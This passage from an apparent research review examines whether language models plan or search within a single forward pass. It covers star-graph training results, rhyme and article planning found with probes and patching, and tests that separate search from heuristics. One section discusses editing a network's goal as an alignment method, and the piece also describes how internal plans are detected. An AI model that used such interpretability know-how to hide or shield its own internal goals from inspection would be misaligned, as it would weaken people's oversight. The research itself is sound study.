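To test discovery, the researchers trained each model on graphs of a single depth and gave it only the correct first step as feedback. A model trained on arms of five edges never saw an easier graph and got no credit for tracing the path back only three edges. They started at a depth of three and increased the depth until the model failed. Every run began from the same untrained or pretrained model, so nothing learned at one depth carried over to the next.

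Guessing works better when there are fewer arms, so they converted accuracy into a skill score. For a graph with $k$ arms,

$$\text{skill} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}.$$

A model's skill is 0 if it picks one of the start's neighbours at random and 1 if it is always right. Getting 70% of graphs right gives a skill of 0.4 on graphs with two arms and 0.67 on graphs with ten.

Each model had separate training runs for 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 arms. Xu and colleagues credited a model with a depth if, in at least one of these runs, it scored so far above chance that a guesser would do as well less than once in 100,000 tries. This is a low threshold, since with ten arms and 100 test graphs, a model passes with 26 correct answers.

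The table shows the number of arm counts, out of five, at which each model beat chance after training. A dash means the researchers had already stopped.

| Model | Training graphs per run | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 100,000 | 4 | 0 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10,000 | 5 | 0 | – | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 10,000 | 5 | 4 | 0 | – |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2,000 | 5 | 5 | 0 | – |
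| Qwen3-32B | 2,000 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

The small transformer has eight layers and 1.6 million parameters, and it learned the task from scratch. The others are existing language models that the researchers trained further (fine-tuned). The number in a Qwen model's name is its size in billions of parameters. Bachmann and Nagarajan had reported that transformers fail on star graphs, but they hadn't looked at arms this short.

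Enlarging the small transformer didn't get it past a depth of three. Xu and colleagues tried up to 32 layers, up to eight attention heads and widths of up to 512, changing one at a time. Every version still did no better than guessing at a depth of four, and some did worse than the original at a depth of three.

The small transformer failed in different ways on wide and deep graphs. With ten arms, it never learned to name a neighbour of the start node. With fewer arms and a depth of four, it learned this but memorised its training graphs instead of learning to pick the right neighbour. Xu and colleagues conclude that wide graphs exceed the model's capacity, whereas deep graphs make the strategy too hard to discover.

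The results for larger models fit this account. All of these models could handle ten arms, but they gained at most two steps of depth. GPT-4o solved graphs with ten arms of three edges each (31 vertices) but failed on graphs with two arms of six edges each (only 13 vertices).

The results at a depth of five seem to depend partly on luck. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect with four or five arms and no better than chance with two, three or ten. It is hard to see why three arms should be harder than four, so the outcome probably depends on the individual training run. Repeating the runs might raise a model's limit by one step.

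The models also differed in their training. The larger ones had already learned from huge amounts of text, and they trained on fewer graphs because fine-tuning them costs more. Xu and colleagues doubt that more data would remove the limit, since accuracy drops from near-perfect to chance when the depth increases by one. But they acknowledge that they can't rule this out for GPT-4o, which trained on only 100 graphs.

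### Carrying a strategy further

Once a model has learned a strategy in training, it can use it on deeper graphs than it could have learned from directly. After training only on graphs of depth five, Qwen3-32B still beat chance at depth eight, whereas models trained directly on depths of six, seven or eight never did. The paper's abstract gives eight as the overall limit, but according to its results section, GPT-4o generalized to four steps beyond its training depth, which would be nine.

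The mistakes on deeper graphs suggest that the fine-tuned models worked back from the goal and ran out of steps. They often named a vertex further along the correct arm, whereas a model that was guessing would name one of the start's neighbours. On the seven-vertex graph, the equivalent mistake would be answering 3 instead of 2. Mistakes of this kind made up 95% of Qwen2.5-7B's errors.

The small transformer also seemed to work backwards from the goal. When it solved graphs with three or more arms, its attention concentrated on the edges of the correct arm. On graphs with four or five arms, the lower layers attended to the goal and the higher layers attended to edges nearer the start. The researchers didn't edit the attention, so they haven't shown that the answer depends on this pattern.

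The language models no longer had difficulty once Xu and colleagues trained them to write out the path backwards from the goal, ending with the correct first step. The models learned this within about 20 weight updates and were then almost perfect at a depth of 20. But each written vertex gets its own forward pass, as in Bachmann and Nagarajan's experiment with backward paths, so this doesn't show that a model could do all the lookups in a single pass.

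The small transformer provides better evidence about a single pass. Xu and colleagues first trained it to write the whole backward path, then removed the written vertices one by one, starting from the goal, until it had to give the answer immediately. It could then solve two-armed graphs with a depth of six, twice the depth it had reached without this method. An eight-layer network therefore had enough capacity for six steps on these graphs, but ordinary training had failed to find suitable weights. On graphs with three or more arms, the method didn't get it past a depth of three, which the researchers attribute to a lack of capacity.

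This helps explain why small networks trained on a mixture of depths can search much further, as in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*. A graph with a depth of five takes four lookups. If there are ten possible operations for each lookup, a network trained only on such graphs has to find one procedure among 10,000, as in Bachmann and Nagarajan's argument. If the training data also include graphs that take one, two and three lookups, the network can learn one lookup at a time, with ten options for each of the four, or 40 in total. It may need even fewer, because every lookup repeats the same operation.

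The two experiments differ in more than the depth of their training graphs. The mixed-depth networks trained on hundreds of millions of examples. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* also points out that that study didn't test star graphs on decoder-only models, in which each token can attend only to earlier ones. Most language models are decoder-only, including those Xu and colleagues used. A direct test would be to train their small transformer on star graphs of mixed depths.

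### GPT-5.4 and newer models

Xu and colleagues couldn't fine-tune GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, so they put three solved examples in the prompt. They also turned off its hidden reasoning. The model beat chance up to a depth of seven and failed at eight. Without the examples, it beat chance up to a depth of five.

These results are difficult to compare with those of the fine-tuned models. The researchers treat seven as a minimum for what GPT-5.4 could discover, because fine-tuning worked at least as well as prompting in the other models. But examples in a prompt don't change a model's weights, so GPT-5.4 must have learned its lookups in earlier training, possibly from problems of many different depths. Its score may therefore measure execution more than discovery.

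The test for beating chance can also miss partial success when there are only 100 graphs for each number of arms. At a depth of six without examples, GPT-5.4 scored above the guessing rate for all five arm counts but never reached the threshold. Its scores add up to about 207 right answers out of 500, compared with about 138 for guessing, and a gap that large is very unlikely to be chance. Its ability seems to fade with depth rather than stop at a depth of five.

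There seem to be no star-graph results for models after GPT-5.4. Some evidence comes from questions that require a model to link several facts, such as which element's atomic number is the age at which Tesla died. Redwood Research tested models on questions like this without a chain of thought. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of the two-fact questions and 34% of the three-fact questions right. Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%, better than its successor, Opus 4.5, so newer models don't always do better.

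Subramani ran an informal comparison in September 2026 between GPT-6 Astra and an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had reportedly solved competition problems without a chain of thought that take people 30 minutes, while earlier models had managed only those that take two or three. Subramani suspected that Astra had trained on the test problems, and so wrote new questions. Several of them ask for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor has an airport named after him, and each version of the question adds a step to finding it:

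| Where the airport is | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The last capital city along the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The last capital along the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The last capital along the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates from 24 prompts that Astra can link four or five facts without writing out intermediate steps, and that Sol can link two or three. The test is small, and a model may sometimes reach the answer while skipping some of the steps. But Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt.

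If the difference is real, it may not come from size. Subramani thinks the likely cause is that Astra is a looped transformer, which passes its activations through the same layers more than once. That would fit the results on small recurrent networks, but Raschka describes the information about Astra's architecture as rumour. The questions also test how many serial steps a model can do when linking facts, which isn't search because the model has no options to compare. A model could improve at them without getting better at choosing between plans.

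### Planning one word

In ordinary text, a model may need to look only one word ahead. For example, the choice of "an" before "accountant" depends on a word the model hasn't written yet.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for calling this planning. The first, forward planning, is that the model has an internal representation of a later word that causes it to write that word. The second, backward planning, is that the same representation also causes it to write earlier words that lead up to the later one. For example, a model that has read "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and may fail to write "Austin" if researchers remove that representation. But it would write "is" next whatever the capital was, so this example meets only the first condition.

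One study tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". Of the 458 examples, 105 called for "an". The two smallest models always wrote "a", a heuristic that is right 77% of the time and needs no look-ahead. The models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters got some of the "an" examples right, and the one with 14 billion got more than 80% of them right.

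The small models could fail even when they were able to work out the later word. In a similar task, some dogs leave and the model has to say how many remain. When only one was left, small models tended to write "there are 1 dog". They could do the subtraction but didn't use its result when choosing the verb.

To see how the larger models did it, Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders. A transcoder approximates one of a model's MLPs using a large set of features. Most of these are inactive at any time, which makes them easier to interpret. In the largest of these models, features for "accountant" were active before the model chose the article, and they strengthened other features that favour "an".

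When the researchers turned off such planning features, the models became less likely to write "an" where they had got it right. Multiplying the features' activity by five made "an" much more likely where the models had got it wrong. This worked in the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter models too, while boosting random features didn't help. Neither change had much effect when the right answer was "a". The models seem to write "a" by default and to need the planned word only to override it.

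The mid-sized models therefore have part of the mechanism. When they wrongly wrote "a", far fewer planning features were active than when they correctly wrote "an".

One objection is that a model might treat "an accountant" as a single long word, which would involve no planning. Hanna and Ameisen reply that this is much less plausible for "is 1 dog", where they found a similar mechanism. But the mechanism doesn't extend to every task of this form. In Spanish, where the article depends on the noun's gender, the models had few planning features, and none chose "la" in more than 60% of the cases that needed it.

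The results show that larger models look ahead more reliably. They can't show whether those models look further ahead, because in all these tasks the planned word comes almost immediately after the article or verb.

### Planning a rhyme

Rhyming couplets test whether a model looks ahead over a longer distance, because the rhyme comes at the end of the second line. Much of this work follows a study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku by Lindsey and colleagues (2025), which *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) summarises. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The planned word had influenced the words before it as well as the rhyme. The study covered only a few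 examples, and outside researchers can't repeat it because the model is closed.

Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning in Qwen-3. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time, but the rhyme usually had little effect on how it began the second line. Near the end of that line, the model attended back to the end of the first line and retrieved the sound it had to match.

They tested this by replacing the features for one rhyme with those for another at the end of the first line. The larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of couplets, which is evidence of forward planning. To look for backward planning, they removed the last word of the second line and had the model fill it in, still steering it towards the new rhyme. The model was no more likely to reach that rhyme from the words it had written under steering than from its original words, so steering hadn't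 changed the earlier words to lead up to the new rhyme. There were a few exceptions over shorter distances, such as a feature for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night".

Maar and colleagues studied 23 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, including some from the Qwen-3 family, and reached a more positive conclusion. They averaged a model's activations over first lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference to the model's activations at the end of a new first line. With this change, Google's Gemma2 9B wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" instead of "Soaring above where true joy will sing".

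They then deleted the first line and the last word of the second line, and asked the model to complete what was left. Every model chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance. The effect was generally weaker in smaller models and in models without instruction tuning (extra training to follow requests).

The two papers conflict partly because they set different standards. Maar and colleagues count any tendency above chance, while Hanna and Ameisen require the new words to lead to the new rhyme better than the old ones did. The subject of a couplet might also explain some of the positive results. If the first line is about night, the second may be about darkness, which makes "light" a likely last word even if the model never planned it.

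The smallest size at which a model counts as planning also depends on which standard is used. Maar and colleagues shifted the choice between "a" and "an" in all 23 models, even those with 1 billion parameters. But a model can respond slightly to a planned word and still write "a" nearly every time.

### Information at the line break

Changing a model's activations at the line break is a better test of planning than changing them at the last word of the first line. The second line has to rhyme with that word, so changing its activations would affect the rhyme even in a model that used the word only when it needed a rhyme. A model that uses information stored at the line break must have computed it before starting the second line.

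In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes on Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters to predict the rhyming word at the end of the second line. In the largest model of each family, the probe was clearly more accurate at the line break than at the first word after it. In Gemma-3, this gap in accuracy grew from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest.

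They then used activation patching to test whether the models relied on this information. For a line ending in "fright", they replaced the activations at the line break with those from the same line ending in "fear". If a model uses what is stored there, it should write a second line that rhymes with "fear".

In Gemma-3-27B, patching the line break at the best layer produced the other rhyme in 63% of completions. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 48% to 78%, because the test used only five pairs of prompts with 20 completions each, and the rate for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. Patching the line break had almost no effect in any other model, including Llama-3.1-70B, which has more than twice as many parameters. Those models relied on the last word of the first line throughout.

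Five pairs are too few for a precise estimate, but the difference between models is probably real. Ma and Rui repeated the comparison with steering on the largest model in each family, using ten rhyme sounds and far more data. Steering at the line break produced the new rhyme in 85% to 95% of Gemma-3-27B's completions and in almost none of the other two models' completions.

A probe can therefore become more accurate as models get larger, even if the models don't use the information. Hanna and Ameisen found a similar gap when they asked models to continue a story by introducing an animal. In some models, a probe could predict the animal fairly well from the activations at the end of the prompt. But when the researchers replaced those activations with ones from another story, the models wrote the other story's animal less than 10% of the time.

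Size alone doesn't explain why Gemma-3-27B differs. Ma and Rui found no effect at the line break in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma-3 model, yet Maar and colleagues could steer the older, smaller Gemma2 9B from there. In both models where the line break matters, a few attention heads seem to produce much of the effect. Ma and Rui traced most of the effect in Gemma-3-27B to five heads that copy information from the last word to the line break. Patching the one, two or three most important heads had almost no effect, but patching all five produced the new rhyme in 46% of completions. Nobody has explained why training produced these heads in some models but not in larger ones.

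### Look-ahead without a comparison

A model that represents a planned word in advance is looking ahead, but not necessarily searching. It can use "rabbit" to choose the earlier words in a line without evaluating any other ending. When researchers suppressed "rabbit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, "habit" took its place, so another rhyme was available, but "habit" may have become active only after "rabbit" was suppressed. To show that the model compared the two, researchers would need to find both words active at once and show that the choice between them depends on how well each would complete the line.

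The star graphs have the same limitation, because backward chaining on them involves no choice between routes. A model with a longer reach on them can follow a longer chain, but it may be no better at comparing alternatives.

### What size changes

Larger models look ahead more reliably and handle graphs with many arms better, but the evidence that they look much further ahead is weak. If Qwen3-32B, which has 64 layers, moved back one edge per layer, as Brinkmann and colleagues' network did, it could follow paths of more than 60 edges. When trained on a single depth, it reached a depth of five and could then extend the strategy to eight. A shortage of layers can't explain such a low limit. Larger models also haven't closed the gap between latent and written planning, since even fairly small language models can manage 20 steps when they write them down.

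None of these comparisons isolates the effect of size. Hanna and Ameisen come closest because they compare models within one family, but they test mostly short distances. Maar and colleagues found that instruction tuning raised the planning measures in models of the same size. If Astra reuses its layers, its advantage over Sol reflects a change in architecture, and a smaller model with the same design might have the same advantage.

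The training method could matter too. With teacher forcing, a model that wrongly predicts "a" still sees the correct "an" before it has to predict "accountant", so its failure to plan doesn't make the next word harder to predict. In reinforcement learning, a model continues from its own output, so a bad word choice affects what it can write next. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this would put more pressure on models to plan. If they are right, latent planning could increase from one model to the next without an increase in parameters.

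## Tests that tell search from heuristics

If latent planning can improve without an increase in model size, researchers can't infer it from parameter count. They need tests that work on a model whose method is unknown. Some tests use only the model's answers, and others read or change its activations. Any of them can give a false positive, where the network appears to search but doesn't, or a false negative, where the network searches but the test misses it.

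### Cases built to break known heuristics

The simplest test uses problems where a known heuristic gives the wrong answer, such as maze B, where stepping towards the exit is the wrong move. It checks whether the model's choice depends on where its actions lead or on a feature that usually goes with the right answer.

Suppose every test graph has two arms and the degree rule always picks the wrong one. A network that follows the rule gets 0%, one that guesses gets 50% and one that searches gets 100%. A score far below chance is therefore good evidence that the network follows the rule. A score of 70% is harder to interpret, because the network might search on 70% of the graphs and follow the rule on the rest, or search on 40% and guess on the rest.

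Even a perfect score only rules out the heuristics the researchers thought of. For example, if every arm has two edges, a network that returns the goal's neighbour also gets 100%.

A network that searches can fail for reasons unrelated to search. It may be unable to read inputs longer than those in training, or, like Leela, it may find the right answer and then discard it. Matching the test inputs to the training data in format and length reduces the first problem.

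### Accuracy by required depth

Another test measures how accuracy changes as problems require the model to look further ahead. If the model searches with a limited number of serial steps, its accuracy should stay high up to some distance and then fall towards chance. If it uses heuristics, its accuracy should decline more gradually, because their cues tend to become less reliable as the distance grows.

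One curve rarely shows whether a network is searching, though. A network that recognises patterns three moves long also has a sharp limit, and a network that has learned to search may stop near the longest distance in its training data, even if it has enough layers to go further. Comparing networks with different numbers of layers is more informative. If each extra layer adds one edge to the range, the network is probably following one edge per layer. If each extra layer doubles the range, it is probably merging reachable sets. There is no reason to expect either result from a network that relies on a collection of fixed patterns.

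The harder problems also must not differ from the easier ones in other ways. Longer arms add vertices to a graph, so accuracy might fall only because the input is bigger. Even a long path needs little look-ahead if all the wrong branches end early.

### Gains from extra computation

If a network searches, running it longer may let it look further ahead. Thinking steps helped the Sokoban agent, for instance. But a network of heuristics might improve too, if it needs the time to carry information across the grid.

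The test can give a false negative if the search has already finished, or if the weights work only for the number of repetitions used in training. It can't be used on a feed-forward network, and letting a language model write a chain of thought instead may only move the search into the text.

If a network uses extra time to search, it should improve most on problems where the obvious first step is wrong. If it only needs the time to pass information around, it should improve about equally on problems of the same size, whether or not the obvious first step is right.

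### Habits that imitate planning

Neuroscientists have a similar difficulty when they test whether a person or an animal plans. Many use the two-step task, in which the subject repeatedly chooses between options A and B. Each option leads to one of two situations, called room 1 and room 2 here. In the original version, A leads to room 1 on 70% of trials and to room 2 on the rest, and B does the reverse. The subject then makes a second choice, which may earn a reward. The chances of reward drift slowly, so the subject has to keep learning which room is better.

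Suppose the subject chooses A, unusually ends up in room 2, and gets a reward. A planner knows that B is the usual way to room 2, so it should switch to B. A subject with a simple habit of repeating whatever came before a reward should choose A again. The standard analysis looks at what the subject does after each kind of trial:

| Previous trial | Planner | Simple habit |
|---|---|---|
| Usual room, reward | Repeats | Repeats |
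| Usual room, no reward | Switches | Switches |
| Unusual room, reward | Switches | Repeats |
| Unusual room, no reward | Repeats | Switches |

In *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) tried this analysis on simulated agents they had programmed themselves, so they knew which ones planned.

They used a simplified version of the task for most of the work because planning barely helps in the original. With the best settings, their planner got a reward on 55.7% of the original trials and the simple habit on 55.8%. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also found in simulations that planning gives no advantage in the original task. In the simplified version, the usual room comes up 80% of the time and there is no second choice. One room gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these odds swap every 50 trials. The planner got a reward on 64.9% of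 trials in this version and the simple habit on 59.4%.

But these changes also made it easier to mistake other strategies for planning, and the simple habit itself now showed part of the planner's pattern. When an agent strongly prefers an option, that option is more likely to be the correct one. After a correct choice, 80% of trials end in one of the two ways that should make a planner repeat it (the usual room with a reward, or the unusual room without one), compared with 20% after an incorrect choice. Those outcomes therefore tended to follow choices the agent already preferred and was likely to repeat anyway. The false signal disappeared when Akam and colleagues adjusted for whether each choice was correct.

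A second agent used four fixed rules. After a reward in room 1 it chose A, and after a reward in room 2 it chose B. If it got no reward, it made the opposite choice. The agent never predicted where an option would lead, yet its rules match the planner in every row of the table, and the adjustment doesn't distinguish the two. The researchers told them apart by checking earlier trials, since the planner's choices depended on several recent trials and this agent's depended only on the last one.

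A third agent kept a running estimate of which room was better, then chose A if it was room 1 and B if it was room 2. It also passed the test that looked further back, and it earned about as much as the planner. To tell this agent from the planner, the researchers had to fit a mathematical model of each strategy to the choices and see which fitted better. They had 100,000 simulated trials for each agent, whereas people usually do about 200 trials of the original task. Fitting also can't identify a strategy that the researchers haven't modeled.

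A better solution is to change the task so that fixed rules stop working. In *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*, the usual destinations of the two options occasionally swap. A planner can adapt by learning the new connections, but the rule "choose A when room 1 is better" fails after a swap.

A more elaborate heuristic could still work with four rules, one for each combination of which room is better and how the rooms are currently connected. But if the task has $n$ features that can each take two values, a heuristic may need as many as $2^n$ rules, or 1,024 for ten features. Graph tests with freshly drawn edges are useful because they have too many combinations for a network to store.

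### Probes for future states

Probes test whether a network's activations contain information about future states or actions. Finding that information doesn't show that the network planned anything. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. When the model has written 2, a probe can correctly predict that it will write 6 two steps later. But the model might only ever add 2 to the last number, and it may not have computed 6 yet. The probe can still predict 6 because it has learned from its training examples that 6 comes two steps after 2.

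The same false positive can occur whenever the present makes the future predictable, as in a corridor with no forks. Researchers should therefore probe at points where several futures are possible and simple features of the input don't predict which one will happen. They should also compare the probe with one trained on the raw input.

A probe can miss a plan if it reads the wrong layer or token, or if the network stores the plan in a form that a simple probe can't read. A more powerful probe reduces that risk, but it is also more likely to compute the future steps itself rather than read them from the network.

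### Patching and ablation

Patching and ablation test whether the network uses the information that a probe found. In Hanna and Ameisen's animal stories, the models mostly didn't seem to use it, since patching in activations from another story left the animal unchanged in more than 70% of cases. The words before the animal weren't specific to it either. One continuation mentioned "a small, curious fox", but "small, curious" describes many other animals.

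An edit may change the output for reasons other than search. It may damage the network, so researchers compare its effect with that of random changes of similar size. The edited activation may also affect the output directly, without any planning. For example, features for "accountant" might favour "an" just because the model represents the two words in similar ways. To check this, Hanna and Ameisen boosted the planning features while holding all the other features fixed. The effect was much weaker, so most of the effect must normally pass through other features, such as those for choosing an article. Even if the effect is indirect, a future state might matter only because it is part of a long memorised pattern, as critics suggested for Leela.

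Ablation gives a false negative when another part of the network can do the same job. It can also miss information that a network carries in an unexpected way. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* describes tokens that attended strongly to every other token except one, and the exception carried the information. Setting the attention weight on that token to zero would change very little because it was already small, so the researchers also tried raising each weight to the largest value in its row.

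To test whether a network compares alternatives, researchers can make one option's predicted result worse and see what happens to that option's score. They should measure the scores before the network converts them to probabilities, since lowering one probability automatically raises the others.

### Reconstructing the algorithm

Tracing the whole computation can provide evidence about all five properties of search, because it shows how the network derives future states and what it does with them. This method is most reliable when researchers also try it on networks that don't use the algorithm, such as the untrained network in the path-merging study.

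That study also shows how a reconstruction can be incomplete. Its method kept only attention operations that merged paths or copied information from vertices reachable from the start or the goal, so it could confirm path-merging but could not rule out a heuristic working alongside it.

A test based on the usual examples of search could miss an unfamiliar algorithm, and NicholasKees and janus suspect that there are many more kinds of search than those examples imply. Circuit tracing can also leave out the important step. Hanna and Ameisen traced circuits with the model's attention pattern held fixed, so the circuits don't show how a feature changes where the model attends. In path-merging, a vertex uses attention to find the next set to merge, so this kind of circuit would omit much of the search.

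Full reconstruction is also expensive. The number of forward passes in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* is

$$L\,n^2\,m\,F,$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $n$ the number of tokens in the input, $m$ the number of inputs and $F$ the number of input features to change. For a six-layer network with 128 tokens, $L n^2$ is about 98,000. For a 64-layer model with 1,000 tokens, it is 64 million, even if each layer has only one attention head.

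### Changing the goal

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), Wentworth proposed changing what an AI pursues by editing its activations or weights. The proposal assumes that the AI has an internal concept of a suitable target, such as what its user intends, and a general search process that can work towards different targets. Researchers would find both, then set the concept as the target of the search. The post reports no experiment. Changing a network's goal would also be a good test of whether it searches, because a network that searches should work out a new plan for the new goal.

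Animal researchers have long used a similar test called outcome devaluation, which Akam and colleagues describe. An animal learns that two levers give different foods. The researchers then make one food unpleasant, for instance by pairing it with illness away from the levers. When the animal returns, the levers no longer give food, so it can't learn anything new from pressing them. An animal that predicts what each lever leads to will prefer the lever for the other food, while one that presses out of habit will treat both levers the same. Using two levers also shows that the animal hasn't just lost its appetite.

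Testing a network for search requires changing more than the goal, because a network that has memorised its answers also responds to the goal. On a graph, researchers should change the edges at the same time. In a maze, they should put the new target behind a wall that requires a detour. A rule that steers towards any marked position could explain how the cheese-seeking network responded to edits. That rule would get stuck at the wall, whereas a search would go around it.

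A network that searches could still fail when given a new goal, because some of its heuristics may work only for the original one. A commenter on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* gives the example of making the chess program Stockfish collect as many pawns as possible. Its search procedure would still run, but its rules for judging who is winning and its tables of solved endgames would be useless. Another commenter suggests that a model might generate ten plans with heuristics and then choose the best. If researchers changed only how the model chooses, the ten plans might all be unsuitable for the new goal.

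Wentworth replies that a general search can produce its own heuristics by ignoring some constraints. For example, ignoring the walls in a maze gives the straight-line distance to any exit. Whether trained networks do this is an open question, so a failed edit is weak evidence against search.

Researchers might also edit the wrong target. A network may split a long trip into stages and use the same search for each. Editing the target of one stage would change the network's route for a while, but it would then go back to pursuing its original goal. Wentworth's proposal therefore requires editing the target of the overall search.

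### Expected results for four kinds of system

The table shows what each test should find in four systems. The first has many heuristics and no search. The second computes reachable sets for every vertex and uses the goal only at the end. The third explores a few options and compares their results. The fourth does the same, but a later preference sometimes replaces its answer.

| Test | Collection of heuristics | Parallel reachability | Search that compares alternatives | Search later overridden |
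|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases that break known heuristics | Fails, unless it has a rule that nobody anticipated | Passes within its range, because it follows the edges | Passes within its range, because it works out results | Fails where the preference favours a wrong answer |
| Accuracy by required depth | Usually declines gradually, as cues become less reliable | Drops at a limit that can double with each layer | Drops at a limit that depends on its serial steps | Uneven, because the preference depends on more than depth |
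| Extra computation | Small gain, once information has spread | Gains until the sets are complete | Gains while useful options remain unexplored | Internal answer improves, but the output may not |
| Probe for future states | Positive if the present makes the future predictable | Positive even for states far from the goal, because it builds every set | Positive for the options it explores | Positive even for solutions it doesn't output |
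| Patching and ablation | Mostly small effects, because many rules overlap | Large effect if the edit adds the goal to a set or removes it | Making one option's result worse favours another | Changes the answer in earlier layers, but perhaps not the output |
| Reconstruction | Many separate rules, with no shared procedure | Repeated merging of sets | Steps that extend options and compare them | A search, then a component that reorders the answers |
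| Changing the goal | Gets stuck on detours, because it doesn't work out routes | Correct at once, because the sets don't depend on the goal | Finds a new route, if its heuristics suit the new goal | Finds a new route internally, but may not follow it |

These are expectations for clear cases. A real network may combine several of the systems, and use different ones on different problems.

### A sequence for an unknown model

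It makes sense to start with cheap tests and use their results to narrow down the expensive ones:

1. Give the model problems on which search and every known heuristic disagree, at several depths and without a chain of thought. Each problem takes one forward pass, so most of the cost is in designing the problems. This can work on a closed model if its developer lets users turn the written reasoning off.
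2. Read the model's preferred answer after each layer, in case it finds a solution and drops it. This requires access to the activations but very little extra computation.
3. Run the model for longer, if its architecture allows. The cost grows with the number of repetitions.
4. Probe for future states at points where several futures are possible. Storing one token's activations from 80 layers of width 8,192 takes about 13 gigabytes for 10,000 prompts, at two bytes per number.
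5. Patch the states that the probes found. Testing every token in every layer would take 80,000 forward passes for a single prompt of 1,000 tokens, so it helps to know where to look.
6. Change the goal on problems that require a detour. Each edit is cheap, but finding where the model represents its goal could take much longer, and there may be no single place.
7. Reconstruct the computation on a few examples. Hanna and Ameisen needed only a minute or two to trace a circuit in a 14-billion-parameter model, and their experiments take about a day on one high-end GPU. However, the method needs transcoders, which can take billions of tokens to train and are rarely available for larger open models.

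If the model's answers match a known heuristic at every layer, the later steps are probably not worth the cost.

Researchers should also run these tests on three controls. The first is an untrained copy of the model, which shows what a method finds in any network with that architecture. It needs no training, so the only extra work is repeating the tests. It is most useful for probes and reconstruction, since an untrained network can't do the task.

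The second control is a network known to solve the same task with heuristics, like the rule-following agents in the two-step task. It shows whether a good heuristic can pass a test meant to detect search. For a large model, researchers could fine-tune a copy on data that reward a shortcut. This requires a training run and a check that the copy hasn't kept some ability to search.

A network known to plan is the hardest control to get at large scale. Small ones exist, such as the graph networks that merge paths, but nobody seems to have traced a complete search through one forward pass of a large language model. Researchers would probably have to train a large model on graph problems of mixed depth and then confirm how it solves them. Confirming this requires the laborious reconstruction that the control is meant to check. Without such a network, researchers can't tell whether a negative result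 means that the model doesn't search or that their tests don't work on models of that size.

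## What results on small models say about large ones

Since nobody has traced a complete search inside a large language model, people often reason about large models from small ones. They may conclude that large models don't search because small ones don't, that large models search the way small ones do, or that a test which detects search in small models will also detect it in large ones. Each inference needs different premises, so evidence for one isn't automatically evidence for the others.

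### From no search in a small model to none in a large one

Suppose researchers train a small network, look for search and find none. To conclude that a larger network wouldn't search either, they need four premises:

- The small network had enough capacity to search on the test problems.
- Its training data rewarded search more than any shortcut.
- The researchers' test would have detected a search if there had been one.
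- Making the network larger wouldn't change the result.

Researchers can easily violate the premise about capacity by accident. Ye and colleagues' two-layer networks can follow paths of up to nine steps, so a network tested on 12-step paths will fail whether or not its training favoured following paths over counting edges. The researchers would learn nothing from this failure about a three-layer network, which can follow paths of up to 27 steps.

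A rough calculation shows how much the premises matter. Consider the claim that training on a certain task makes networks search if they have the capacity. If the claim is true, let $c$ be the chance that this particular small network searches, and $s$ the chance that the test detects a search when there is one. Suppose also that the network wouldn't search if the claim were false, and that the test never gives a false positive. A negative result then multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by

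$$1 - cs.$$

For someone who starts out thinking the claim is 50% likely, the result has these effects:

| Chance the small network would search | Chance the test would detect it | Belief in the claim after a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 50% |
| 90% | 50% | 35% |
| 90% | 90% | 16% |

The two-layer network on paths of length 12 belongs in the top row, where even a perfect test would leave the belief at 50%.

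Whether a negative result carries over to larger models depends on what caused it, so the model's small size alone is not a reason to dismiss it. Ye and colleagues' deeper networks still learned a shortcut, and Xu and colleagues' small transformer reached no greater depth with 32 layers than with eight. More layers can fix a shortage of serial steps, but they don't remove a shortcut from the training data or make a search procedure easy to learn. If the data caused the negative result, it may well carry over to a large model trained on the same data, but not to one trained on better data.

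The premise about size is hard to check with a single model. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) tested open models of up to 14 billion parameters. Each model was given a starting arrangement of four letters in four boxes, followed by a list of swaps, and had to give the final arrangement. Guessing among the 24 possible arrangements is right about 4% of the time.

When the Qwen3 models had to answer immediately, accuracy at tracking boxes through two swaps rose from 9% for the smallest model to 58% for the largest. With four or more swaps, even the largest models did no better than guessing. Someone who tested only the smallest model on two swaps would have wrongly predicted that the largest couldn't do them, and someone who tested every model only on four or more would have concluded that size made no difference. Tracking boxes isn't search, but the same problem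 would arise in a study of search.

### From search in a small model to the same search in a large one

A large model might search the same way as a small one if its task is similar, if the small model's method is still the best available to a network with more layers and storage, and if no other method usually determines the answer.

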